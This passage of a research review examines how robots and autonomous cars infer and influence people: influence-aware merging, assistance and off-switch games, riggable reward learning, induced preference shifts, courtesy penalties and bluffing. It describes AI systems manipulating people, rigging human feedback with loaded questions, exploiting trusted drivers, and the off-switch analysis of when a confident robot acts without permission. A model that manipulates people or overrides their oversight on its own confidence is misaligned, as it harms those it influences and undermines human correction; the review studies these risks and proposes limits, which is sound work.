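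The most serious difference may be that robots can learn people's weak points. A human driver has only a moment to guess how a stranger will react, while a robot can draw on records of thousands of earlier encounters. Hong and colleagues' cooking robots learned from recordings how to influence people, even though nobody in the recordings had demonstrated the full manoeuvre. In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) list manipulation and loss of autonomy among the risks of robots that adapt to individual users. They suggest that a robot's physical presence can make people more susceptible to its influence, though they report mixed results on whether that presence increases trust.

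Their paper is about people who use a robot, who can sometimes choose its settings. Someone driving in the lane next to a self-driving car can't, and may not know that the car is estimating how cautious they are.

A robot might also change people to make them more predictable, and so easier to plan around. Franklin and Ashton (2022), in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, argue that when robots adapt to people's preferences, they change people's behaviour, which can in turn change their preferences. Franklin and Ashton did not test this experimentally, but Wang and colleagues had already rewarded a simulated robot for keeping the other party's strategy from changing. With people, that reward would favour a robot that keeps a cautious driver cautious, provided the driver's caution suits the robot's task.

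## How does steering people compare with inferring what they want and deferring to it?

A car can benefit from a cautious driver's braking because its reward leaves out the driver's losses. Some AI safety researchers have proposed a robot that instead estimates what a person wants, tries to bring it about, and leaves the decision to the person when it isn't sure. This robot can use the same estimate of the person's reward as an influence planner does, also learned by inverse reinforcement learning.

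### One estimate, two uses

Sadigh's planner uses the driver's reward only to predict the driver's response, and then picks the plan that is best for the car. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed what researchers now call an *assistance game*, in which the robot's reward is the person's reward. The robot looks for the policy $\pi_R$ that solves

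$$\max_{\pi_R} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s^t, a_H^t, a_R^t; \theta)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for what the person wants and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The person knows $\theta$. The robot has only a belief $b$, which gives each possible $\theta$ a probability and changes as the robot watches the person act. Both receive the same reward at every step, so the robot can't gain at the person's expense. It doesn't take over the person's desires either. If it learns that someone likes coffee in the morning, its job is to get coffee for that person.

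The game also gives the person a reason to influence the robot. In an example from the paper, a person values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. If the person makes two staples, which would be best if they were working alone, the robot infers a preference for staples and makes 90 of them, for a total of about 46.9 points. If the person makes one of each, they lose 0.02 points on their own items, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total rises to 51.

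Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this kind of teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The robot did better afterwards when the demonstrator had chosen an informative route rather than the best one. The demonstrator was an algorithm, so the test provides little evidence about how people teach.

An assistance robot can still influence people, as Dragan's robot did with the mug, but its reward can rise only if the person's does.

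Solving the game is hard because the robot has to plan over everything the person might want as well as the state of the world. The best pair of policies also assumes that the person and the robot could agree beforehand on how to read each other's actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) finds exact solutions for problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty, using an approximation that limits how many times each side reasons about the other's reasoning. These problems are closer to making staples than to living with someone for a year.

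### Treating a stated goal as evidence

Designers can also tell a robot what they want by writing a reward function, but they may get it wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) has the robot treat the stated reward as evidence about the true one. This assumes, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, that designers tend to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the environment where they train the robot. The stated reward therefore gives little evidence about what they want in situations that never came up there.

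Suppose a designer trains a car on an empty track, rewarding progress and penalising collisions. The designer may also want the car to avoid making other drivers brake. But a penalty for that wouldn't change how the car drives on an empty track, so leaving it out is no evidence that the designer doesn't care.

In the merge from the start of this report, pulling ahead scores 5 if the designer doesn't mind the other driver braking, and 1 if the designer would count the braking as a loss of 4 points. Dropping behind scores 2 in both cases. If the two cases are equally likely, pulling ahead is better on average, with 3 points. But *Inverse Reward Design* has the robot avoid situations whose value is very uncertain, and a car that does this would drop behind.

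The car acts considerately here only on the designer's behalf. Its calculation includes uncertainty about what the designer wants, but not the driver's own wishes.

### Why an uncertain robot lets people stop it

A robot that is uncertain what a person wants can also have a reason to let that person decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is considering an action worth $U$ to a person but doesn't know $U$. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

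A rational person who knows $U$ allows the action if it is positive and stops it if it is negative. Deferring is therefore worth $\max(U, 0)$ in each case. Without the person's answer, the best the robot can do is to act if the average value is positive and switch itself off otherwise. Deferring is never worse:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

For any value of $U$, $\max(U,0)$ is at least $U$ and at least 0, so its average is at least the average of $U$ and at least 0. For example, suppose $U$ is equally likely to be $+2$ or $-1$.

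| Robot's choice | If $U = +2$ | If $U = -1$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the person | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Deferring is worth half a point more than acting, because the person prevents the bad outcome. The robot leaves the switch alone without a separate instruction to do so, because the person's decision carries information about $U$.

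The advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that $U$ is $+2$, acting is worth 1.97 and deferring 1.98, so even a small chance of human error would make acting the better choice.

### When deferring stops paying

Suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability $e$. In the even-odds example, deferring is then worth $1 - 1.5e$, so the robot should defer only if the person errs less than a third of the time. The robot that is 99% sure should act without permission if the person errs more than about once in 200 cases.

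Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, and $\pi'$ is how steeply that probability rises with $U$. $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is unsure and the person responds reliably to what is at stake. The second is the value that would be lost if the overruling were random. $\Delta$ is negative when the robot is confident and the overseer is unreliable.

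Sometimes a robot is right not to defer. The paper's example is that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. But the same calculation lets a robot override a competent adult if its confidence is misplaced or it underestimates the adult, and both its confidence and its estimate of the adult come from its own model.

A designer could try to prevent this by making the robot very unsure of everything, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Excess uncertainty hurt more as the number of possible actions grew, since the robot also has to pick which action to propose.

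Asking can also take too much time or effort to be worthwhile, although the original game puts no penalty on it. If asking reduces the robot's payoff by $c$, the robot in the table should ask only if $c$ is below 0.5. A kitchen robot usually has time to ask, but a car nearing the end of its lane at motorway speed has a couple of seconds and no good way to question the driver beside it.

The inequality also assumes that the robot can't change the person's answer. In the off-switch game it has no reason to, because it receives $U$ whatever the person says, and tricking someone into allowing a harmful action would lower its own payoff. It does have a reason if the answer decides which reward the robot then maximises. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) points out that when an agent learns its reward function while maximising it, human feedback becomes a target for optimisation.

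Suppose a car asks its passenger whether to drive assertively or calmly, and the answer determines which reward is used to score the trip. The car can earn 5 points under the assertive reward and 3 under the calm one. If the question is neutral, half of passengers say "assertive", so the expected score is 4. If the question is loaded, such as "Shall I avoid unnecessary delays?", 90% agree, and the expected score rises to 4.8 without making any passenger happier. The paper calls a learning process like this *riggable*.

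The learning process is safest when it is *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the reward function depends only on facts outside the agent's control. Learning then works like ordinary Bayesian updating, and the car can only discover the passenger's preference. In an intermediate case, the agent influences the process without shifting the average result. Suppose the car tosses a coin instead of asking the passenger. It still ends up with each reward half the time, but the passenger's wishes no longer determine which one.

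The paper proposes a "counterfactual" method that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Roughly, the agent tries to maximize the reward function it would have learned by following a fixed default policy. The car, for example, could act on the answer the passenger would have given to the neutral question. The car's actual wording can't change that answer, so it gains nothing by asking a loaded question. But it needs a good enough model of the passenger to estimate an answer it may never hear.

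### Whose objectives count?

Deference protects the person the robot defers to, who in the merge is usually the passenger. If the car asked its passenger whether to pull in ahead, the passenger would say yes, because pulling ahead is worth 5 points to the passenger and dropping behind is worth 2. The driver in the next lane would then brake and lose 2 points, the same result as with the influence planner.

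The 2016 assistance game has one human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave groups with competing objectives to future work. A natural extension is to add everyone's scores together. With the scores used so far, pulling ahead gives the higher total.

| The car's move | Passenger | Other driver | Sum | Sum with the driver's scores doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull in ahead | 5 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
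| Drop in behind | 2 | 5 | 7 | 12 |

Doubling the driver's scores reverses the result but doesn't change what the driver would do, because a driver who always takes the best option prefers 10 to 6 just as reliably as 5 to 3. The car therefore can't learn which sum to use by watching that driver. If the driver sometimes picks a worse option, stronger preferences should make the choices more consistent, but so would paying closer attention to the road.

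Inverse reinforcement learning can estimate what each person prefers, but the manufacturer, a regulator or the public still has to decide how many seconds a passenger must save to justify making a stranger brake.

In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study robots that serve several people with different aims. They note that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply to these games, and that people may have a reason to mislead the robot about what they want. In one of their games, people first choose among options to show their preferences, and the robot then maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs. Someone can sway the robot by pretending to care more than they do, but to do this they have to choose options that are worse for them.

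The same would happen on a road. Suppose a car drops behind any driver who seems to mind braking a great deal. Our driver, who would lose 2 points by braking, can speed up and close the gap to look more upset than they are. This is worth doing if the effort and risk lose them 1 point, but not if they lose them 3, in which case the car can trust the signal. When it is worth doing, driving aggressively is an effective way to get the car to take one's preferences into account. Fickinger and colleagues explore how far such losses deter people from exaggerating.

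The car can't solve the problem by always deferring to whoever is nearby, either. It would wait forever at a busy merge, and its passenger has wishes too.

### Pushing people to find out what they want

Inferring what people want can require influencing them, because people often reveal what they want, or what kind of driver they are, only when something forces them to choose. Two drivers cruising in an empty lane look the same even if only one would brake for a merging car.

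*Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a car that plans to nudge into a driver's lane so that it can learn the driver's style from the reaction. In simulation and in a user study, this method estimated drivers' internal states significantly better than passive observation did.

The earlier example shows how much a probe can be worth. Accommodating drivers brake for 90% of merges, and stubborn drivers, who are equally common, brake for 30%. If a completed merge earns 5 points and an aborted one loses 10, a car that can't tell the two types apart loses 1 point on average by trying to merge, so it waits.

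Now suppose the car edges towards the line first, and drivers ease off in response as often as they brake for a merge. If this driver eases off, the probability that they are accommodating rises from 50% to 75%. The chance that they will brake for the full merge is then also 75%, so merging is worth 1.25 points on average. If the driver holds their speed, the car goes back to waiting. Since 60% of drivers ease off, the option to probe is worth 0.75 points on average.

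That figure leaves out the nudge's effect on the driver, who may be startled by a car that isn't yet planning to merge. The car uses drivers' responses to find the ones who give way, then merges in front of them. A car designed to be considerate could use the same probe to find drivers it should leave alone, so better inference doesn't by itself make a robot more deferential.

A robot that only observes people can misjudge what they want because its own presence affects what they do. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) simulates a driver who wants to travel at 25 metres per second but is behind an autonomous car doing 20. If the car only observes, it infers that the driver wants to go at about 20, because it is blocking the driver from going faster.

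The car alternates between five seconds of observation and five seconds of probing. When probing, it chooses the actions it expects to change its current belief the most. After 50 seconds, it estimated the driver's desired speed at 23.56 metres per second, while the passive car estimated 19.86. This is one simulated scenario with one standard driver model, so it is more useful for showing how probing works than for measuring how much it helps.

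The car then acted on its estimate. The researchers set a cutoff of 23 metres per second, above which the car should get the driver to move to the faster lane. It slowed down in front of the driver beside the widest gap in that lane, and the driver changed lanes. This arguably helped the driver, who did want to go faster, but blocking was only one way to use the estimate, and the driver had no say in it. In the researchers' other case study, the autonomous car merged first and then slowed down to open a gap so that the human driver could merge too.

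#### Choosing moments that reveal a goal

Ghose and colleagues apply the idea to longer tasks. They call the moments that separate one goal from another *critical decision points*. To find them, the robot compares its predictions of the person's next action for each pair of possible goals, and it adds up the differences:

$$M = \sum_{i<j} D(p_i, p_j)$$

Here $p_i$ is the set of probabilities for the next action of someone pursuing goal $i$, given the task so far, and $D$ measures how much two such sets differ. A high $M$ means that the person's next action will reveal a lot about which goal they are pursuing.

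In the cooking task, a person and a robot take turns preparing one of 30 meals, and only the person knows which. Salad and stew, for example, share many ingredients, so the robot fetches those and leaves the person to decide whether the kale goes into the bowl or the pan. This uses up the steps that fit many recipes and pushes the person towards one that fits only a few. It also lets the robot help before it knows which meal the person wants.

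The researchers ran the 30 recipes three times in simulation. A perfectly coordinated pair needs 18.7 steps on average.

| Robot | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Steers towards critical decision points and does useful shared work | 0.70 |
| Maximises information, adapted from the 2016 probing method | 7.02 |
| Steers towards critical decision points but ignores the history of the task | 9.46 |
| Updates its belief from what it sees, without steering | 11.0 |

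The probing robot often wasted its turns, for instance by fetching an onion for a smoothie. An unhelpful probe matters more when the robot is supposed to be making half the meal than in a one-second encounter on the road. Part of the gap may come from having to adapt a method designed for cars to cooking in turns.

The simulated people followed recipes that the robot's model already covered, never made mistakes and never changed their minds. In the two demonstrations on a real robot arm, one of the researchers played the human. These results show that steering can speed up inference when the robot's list of possible goals includes the person's actual goal. The experiments didn't test how real cooks would react to a partner that keeps leaving them the step that reveals which recipe they are following.

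Asking "Salad or stew?" would settle much of this. Ghose and colleagues leave language out on purpose, to see how much a robot can learn from actions alone. They argue that repeated questions are a burden, and that even a clear request for oatmeal leaves open which toppings the person wants.

The hide-and-seek version involves inference without any deference, because the seeking robot works out what the hider wants in order to prevent it. The seeker shows itself to make the hider flee, then moves out of view and watches where the hider goes next. In trials with real robots, where a researcher again steered the hider, the seeker caught it in 27 steps on average, 24 fewer than a robot that gave chase whenever the hider was in view.

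### What if influence changes what people want?

Assistance games treat $\theta$ as fixed. If a robot's actions change what a person wants, the robot will read the change as new evidence about what the person wanted all along. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace this assumption with a model in which wants can move. At each step, the system's action $a_t$ affects both the world and the person:

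$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The variable $\theta_t$ covers anything that affects how the person judges outcomes at time $t$, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The system influences the person's reward if $\theta$ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy content to a man named Bob. By his present standards, the first showing is worth −100 points, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further showing at +100. The total after three steps is +100, so a system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, although he would have objected at the start.

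We can't tell from the arithmetic whether this is wrong. If the content were difficult music that Bob came to love, the numbers could be the same and many people would approve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight candidate objectives and conclude that the mathematical structure is sometimes not enough to determine the right one.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
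| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | People can't outgrow their first wishes |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the system | It gives up on helping people improve on that, and can still influence them badly |
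| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the system doesn't change how they develop | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Quick forms of influence still pay, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version of the person, each at least as well off as without the system | Often only inaction qualifies |

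Maximising a person's initial reward can still lead a system to change them, though this is easy to miss. In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but becoming one would make him hate being a poet. A system that maximises his initial reward would encourage him to become one and then keep him at it, even though he is unhappy.

Planning fewer steps ahead doesn't reliably help either. It rules out influence that takes many steps to work or to produce a reward, but it also leaves out long-term harms, such as the trust a site loses by showing clickbait. If a robot car meets the same commuter every day, planning across many encounters gives it more chances to influence how the commuter drives, but also lets it predict that the commuter will start driving round it.

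The last row of the table is the paper's own proposal. It allows only policies that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as the system doing nothing, and from these it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. In Bob's case, only leaving him alone qualifies. The paper's dilemma is that a designer can either choose a cautious objective that often forbids doing anything, or decide which influence is acceptable and risk getting it wrong.

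The examples are deliberately tiny. They prove that each objective can fail, but don't show how often it would. The model also assumes that the system knows exactly how people's wants change. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the conflict remains even with perfect knowledge. That seems right about the choice of objective, though a robot that had to learn these changes from data would also get some of them wrong.

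The dilemma affects even a car that counts other drivers' losses. Suppose a driver loses 2 points each time the car merges ahead, but becomes resigned to it after five merges and then loses only 0.5 each time. If the car uses the driver's current reward, the total loss over 20 merges is 17.5 points rather than 40, so wearing the driver down looks like an improvement. If it keeps using the initial reward, it still counts a loss of 2 points per merge even for a driver who has sincerely decided that merging cars are no trouble.

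Comparing both versions of the driver with what would have happened without the car avoids choosing between them, but it requires a clear definition of doing nothing. For an app, that could mean staying closed. It is harder to define for a car, because even stopping in its lane changes what everyone behind it will do.

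## How can a robot's influence on people be limited?

A safety monitor can keep a robot from hitting people, but it doesn't help a cautious driver who brakes hard every time the robot merges. To protect that driver, a designer can penalise the robot for causing losses or changing what people want, or give it no reward for gains that come through people's reactions. The designer can also make the robot's aims public, so that people can decide for themselves how to respond. Most of these limits again need a baseline for what would have happened otherwise.

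### Charging the robot for other people's losses

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, argue that selfish reward functions did little harm while robot cars simply kept out of people's way. Once planners took people's reactions into account, the cars began to cut people off. Sun and colleagues therefore add a *courtesy term*, a penalty for the extra cost that the car's plan imposes on another driver. The car minimises

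$$C_R = C_{\text{self}} + \lambda \max\big(0,\; C_H - C_{\text{alt}}\big)$$

where costs are rewards with the sign reversed. $C_{\text{self}}$ is the car's own cost, and $C_H$ is the driver's cost when they respond to the car's plan. $C_{\text{alt}}$ is the lowest cost the driver could have had in some alternative situation, and $\lambda$ sets how much courtesy counts. The paper tries three alternatives:

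- The robot car isn't there.
- The robot car does whatever is best for the driver.
- The robot car carries on as before, for example at a constant speed.

In an ordinary merge, the choice of comparison makes no difference, because the driver continues undisturbed in all three cases. It matters when a person wants to turn right into the path of an approaching robot car. If the comparison is with an absent or perfectly helpful car, the robot slows down and lets the person go first. If it is with a car that carries on, the robot goes first, because the person would have had to wait anyway.

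$C_{\text{alt}}$ is the same whatever the car plans, so subtracting it can't by itself change which plan has the lowest cost. It matters only when a plan would leave the driver better off than in the alternative, because the formula then sets the courtesy term to zero instead of rewarding the car. Sun and colleagues justify this by pointing out that people mind losses more than they value gains. No plan can leave the driver better off than a perfectly helpful car would, so when that is the alternative, the courtesy term has the same effect as adding the driver's whole cost.

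In the merge example, the driver loses nothing if the car isn't there, so a courteous car maximises $R_R + \lambda R_H$. For the cautious driver with $k = 3$, this sum is $6m - m^2/2 - 6\lambda m^2$. The best intrusion is $m = 6/(1 + 12\lambda)$, capped at 1, which is the whole lane.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Intrusion $m$ | Robot's reward | Driver's loss | Sum of both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
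| 0 | 1 | 5.5 | 6 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 4.78 | 4.41 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 2.66 | 1.28 | 1.38 |

The selfish merge harms the driver more than it benefits the robot. But the car still takes the whole lane when the weight it gives to the driver's interests, $\lambda$, is anything up to about 0.42. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully say that its car considers other drivers, even if it merges in front of this driver exactly as a selfish car would.

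Comparing the car's plan with carrying on as before also leaves a loophole. Sun and colleagues' car replans every tenth of a second, each time comparing its new plan with what it was doing a moment earlier. If the car in the example is already on course for $m = 0.8$, the courtesy term adds no penalty for values of $m$ up to 0.8. The car then moves in by 0.8 instead of 0.46, even with $\lambda = 1$.

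In Sun and colleagues' simulations, robot cars that gave more weight to courtesy left larger gaps when they merged, and one merged behind a faster driver instead of cutting in front. In another test, an obstacle forced the robot car to use the oncoming lane. With a high enough weight on courtesy, it backed up to block a third vehicle that would have got in the oncoming driver's way. The third vehicle had no human driver in the simulation, but on a real road it might have one. Sun and colleagues leave courtesy towards several people at once to future work.

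They also asked whether people drive courteously themselves. They took 153 lane changes from recordings of Interstate 80 in California, used 100 to learn two versions of a cost function by inverse reinforcement learning, and kept 53 for testing. The first version covered speed, comfort, progress towards the target lane and distance from other cars, and the second added the courtesy term. On the test cases, the version with courtesy produced paths significantly closer to what the drivers did and left more room for the car behind.

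Because these were new cases, the improvement isn't just the better fit that any additional term gives on training data. It is weaker evidence about motives, since a driver who fears being hit from behind also leaves room. Sun and colleagues doubt that a car should copy people's level of courtesy. They suggest that designers might set the weight higher, especially when the car is empty, but they admit that the right weight is hard to choose.

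#### How selfish should the car be?

Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, tried different weights with people. A robot car and a human-driven car started side by side, and each had to get into the other's lane before the road ended. The robot maximised

$$\alpha R_R + (1-\alpha) R_H$$

where $\alpha$ is its *selfishness factor*. At 1 it counts only its own reward, and at 0 only the human's. The researchers recruited 21 people and kept the 19 who had a driving licence. Participants steered with a keyboard, looking down on the road, and didn't know that software was driving the other car. The table shows how often each car failed to reach its lane.

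| Selfishness factor | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human failed | 15.2% | 10.3% | 7.5% | 4.3% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| Robot failed | 52.2% | 10.3% | 7.5% | 2.1% | 6.3% | 6.7% |

When both cars succeeded, people merged significantly sooner at 0.6 than at 1 ($p < 0.05$), and the robot did at least as well as when it was selfish. The differences in failure rates are less convincing. The 325 trials were spread across six settings, so the gap between 4.3% and 8.3% is only a few failed merges.

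The completely unselfish car did badly because it had no preference about its own lane. It sometimes wandered back and forth after the person had merged. Participants rated it the least considerate, perhaps because they couldn't tell what it was trying to do.

The study can't show how much of the benefit came from the robot's consideration for the human, because changing $\alpha$ also changes how the robot predicts the human will drive. The planner chooses actions for both cars to maximise the joint score, then uses the actions it chose for the human as its prediction. At $\alpha = 1$, it therefore expects the human to drive in whatever way suits the robot. Bansal and colleagues think this wrong prediction is why the selfish car did worse even on its own objective. A cleaner test would keep the prediction the same and vary only the weight $\alpha$.

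*Social value orientation*, a measure from psychology, expresses the same trade-off as an angle. Someone with angle $\omega$ maximises $\cos\omega$ times their own reward plus $\sin\omega$ times the other person's, so 0° is selfish and 45° counts both equally. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting et al., 2019) applied it to driving. The three weights are related by $\lambda = (1-\alpha)/\alpha = \tan\omega$, so a selfishness factor of $\alpha = 0.6$ corresponds to $\lambda \approx 0.67$ and an angle of about 34°. A car that counts other people's rewards can still plan on their reactions, and Mun and colleagues list Schwarting's paper among methods that shape people's behaviour.

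All these weights depend on the units of $R_H$, which the car can't learn by watching drivers. Doubling a driver's scores has the same effect on the car as doubling $\lambda$. A regulator who required $\lambda = 1$ would achieve little without also setting how many points a second of delay or a hard stop is worth.

### Giving no credit for people's reactions

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a limit for cases where nobody can say how much each effect on a person should count. They call part of a system's environment *delicate* if its proper state is hard to specify and deliberately changing it could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The designer removes the system's incentive to change those beliefs, rather than specifying which beliefs are good.

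To do this, the system scores each action as if the delicate part developed the way it would have under a fixed default action. If the delicate part is the other driver's behaviour, the planning formula becomes

$$\mathbf{a}_R^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{a}_R} \; R_R\big(s^0, \mathbf{a}_R, g(s^0, \bar{\mathbf{a}}_R)\big)$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{a}}_R$ is the default plan, such as staying in lane. The car still has a response model, but uses it only to predict what the driver would do if the car followed the default.

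In the merge example, a driver doesn't brake for a car that stays in its lane, so the robot plans with $b = 0$ and moves in by $m = 0.375$. The driver still brakes, but the robot no longer takes more of the lane in expectation of the braking. It makes the same move as the robot that treats the driver as a moving obstacle, and like that robot, it would get stuck in a crowded corridor, where it needs people to step aside.

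Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent fetching an ice cream. The long way earns 1 point because the ice cream melts. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The new agent scores its plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. Pushing the person then gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

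The objective doesn't penalize influence itself, so it is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. In a simulated recommendation system, users became more interested in whatever it showed them. The method slowed this drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but even completely random recommendations caused some drift. Drivers aren't stable in this sense either, because they brake for a car that moves into their lane whether or not the move was planned to make them brake.

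A car that plans as if the driver won't react to it can still influence the driver if it replans. If each new plan takes the driver's current braking as given, the car ends up with the whole lane, like the earlier robot that alternated between its own plan and the driver's response. This happens even though no single plan counts the benefit of a reaction the car is about to cause. Farquhar and colleagues require that the assumed behaviour not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, so the car would have to keep estimating what the driver would be doing if the car had never moved over. It would also need to distinguish braking that it caused from braking by a driver who had decided to let it in.

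No experiment can measure that difference directly once the effects extend over several steps. Farquhar and colleagues say that designers can compute it in a simulation or estimate it by making further assumptions. For a car, the simulation would contain the same model of human response whose errors caused the problems described earlier.

A designer could instead treat only people's beliefs about the robot as delicate. The robot could then rely on people to make room but would gain nothing by misleading them. In the plate-carrying example, the robot carried one plate so that its partner would think carrying was hard for it. If its planner assumed the partner would believe what they would have believed after an honest first round, the only effect of pretending would be one plate fewer on the table. This approach seems to suit robots better than ignoring every reaction, although Farquhar and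 colleagues point out that beliefs are hard to observe.

### Penalising changes in what people want

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) study systems that choose what to show people online. Such systems can increase engagement by making users easier to please. Carroll and colleagues note that a system can influence people in systematically undesirable ways even if it has no incentive to influence them, so they penalise the influence itself.

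They first train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates each user's preferences and simulates how these would change under a new system before anyone deploys it. The designer then specifies some "safe shifts", which are changes in preferences that seem unlikely to be a problem, and measures how far the predicted changes depart from them:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^\top u_t^{\pi} - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\big]$$

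Here $x_t$ is the item the user picks at time $t$. Its value is $x_t^\top u_t^{\pi}$ under the preferences the user has developed with the system, and $x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}$ under the preferences they would have had after a safe shift. $D$ is large if users like the items they pick mainly because the system has changed their preferences.

In a simulation, a system trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards one spot. A system that optimised only for immediate engagement did this too, but less. On the researchers' measure, the long-term system scored 35% worse than the short-term one, which scored 40% worse than a system trained with the penalty. Users still engaged with the penalised system. The simulated users followed a model of preference change from earlier research, so the results are weak evidence of how much real people's preferences would shift.

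In driving, the penalty could stop a car from benefiting by wearing people down. In the earlier example, a driver becomes resigned after five merges and then loses 0.5 points per merge instead of 2, so the recorded loss over 20 merges is 22.5 points smaller. If the driver's initial preferences are used as the safe ones, each of the last 15 merges adds 1.5 to $D$, for a total of 22.5. A penalty of one point per unit of $D$ then cancels the apparent improvement.

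But people also change for reasons unrelated to this car. Suppose the driver would have got used to automated cars anyway and would by then lose only 1 point per merge. Compared with that, $D$ is 7.5. Carroll and colleagues discuss both kinds of comparison, and call a user's initial preferences a very crude choice of baseline. As an alternative, they use "natural" change, which they approximate by how preferences would develop with a recommender that picks items at random.

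There is no good equivalent baseline for a car. Driving at random would be dangerous and would change people's behaviour more than almost anything else. A designer could compare the robot with a typical human driver, but this would treat whatever people have learned to tolerate from each other as natural. Carroll and colleagues accept that no list of safe shifts will be complete, so the penalty will also rule out some harmless systems. It might, for example, rule out a robot that helps a nervous driver become more confident.

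### Letting people know what the robot is after

People can protect themselves better if they understand what a robot is trying to do. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) used a simulated car's driving to teach people its reward function. Driving on an empty road reveals little about how the car weighs safety against speed, so the researchers used an algorithm to search 21,216 highway scenes for those in which its behaviour would reveal the most about its reward function.

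The algorithm needs a model of how people learn from examples. If people are modeled as perfect reasoners, one example is enough to identify the robot's reward function, because every other candidate would have produced a slightly different path. Real people can't see such small differences. In the best of the alternative models, people rule out a reward function only if it would have produced a visibly different path.

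Online participants watched the examples and then tried to identify the car's path in six new scenes. The 161 people who passed an attention check did better with examples from the best model than with the single example ($p = 0.025$). But those examples didn't significantly outperform randomly chosen ones ($p = 0.23$) until the researchers added examples to cover every type of manoeuvre ($p = 0.049$, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). People who saw the car merge ahead but never behind tended to conclude that it always merges ahead, and did worse on the missing manoeuvre than people who had seen neither.

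This suggests that seeing a few impressive demonstrations could leave people with a worse idea of a car than seeing none. Buyers or passengers also seem more likely to sit through a lesson than every driver they might meet. Even people who understand what a car is doing can't always resist it, as with an assertive merge.

#### How much trust does open influence need?

The car that announces how often its forward nudges are bluffs can influence only drivers who trust it enough. Peng and colleagues derive the minimum on a scale from 0, for a driver who ignores the signal, to 1, for one who fully believes the announced odds:

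$$\tau^* = \frac{2(1-q) - rq}{(1-q)(r+2)}$$

where $q$ is the chance that the car will go and $r$ is how bad a crash is for the driver compared with the benefit of driving on when the car stops. With the values in their simulation, $q = 0.2$ and $r = 3$, the minimum is 0.25. If trust is lower than that, Peng and colleagues have the car fall back on a safe policy such as always yielding.

So the car loses its influence over people who distrust it, which is a real limit. Above the minimum, however, it bluffs as often as it can while still making drivers wait. The same equations give these rates when the car intends to stop:

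| Driver's trust | Share of stops at which the car bluffs |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 22% |
| 1 | 37.5% |

The car bluffs most with the people who trust it most. Mun and colleagues object that the method assumes people don't change, and their own BAIT controller treats trust as something that influence can use up. If drivers' trust falls after each bluff, the car in the last row would lose it fastest.

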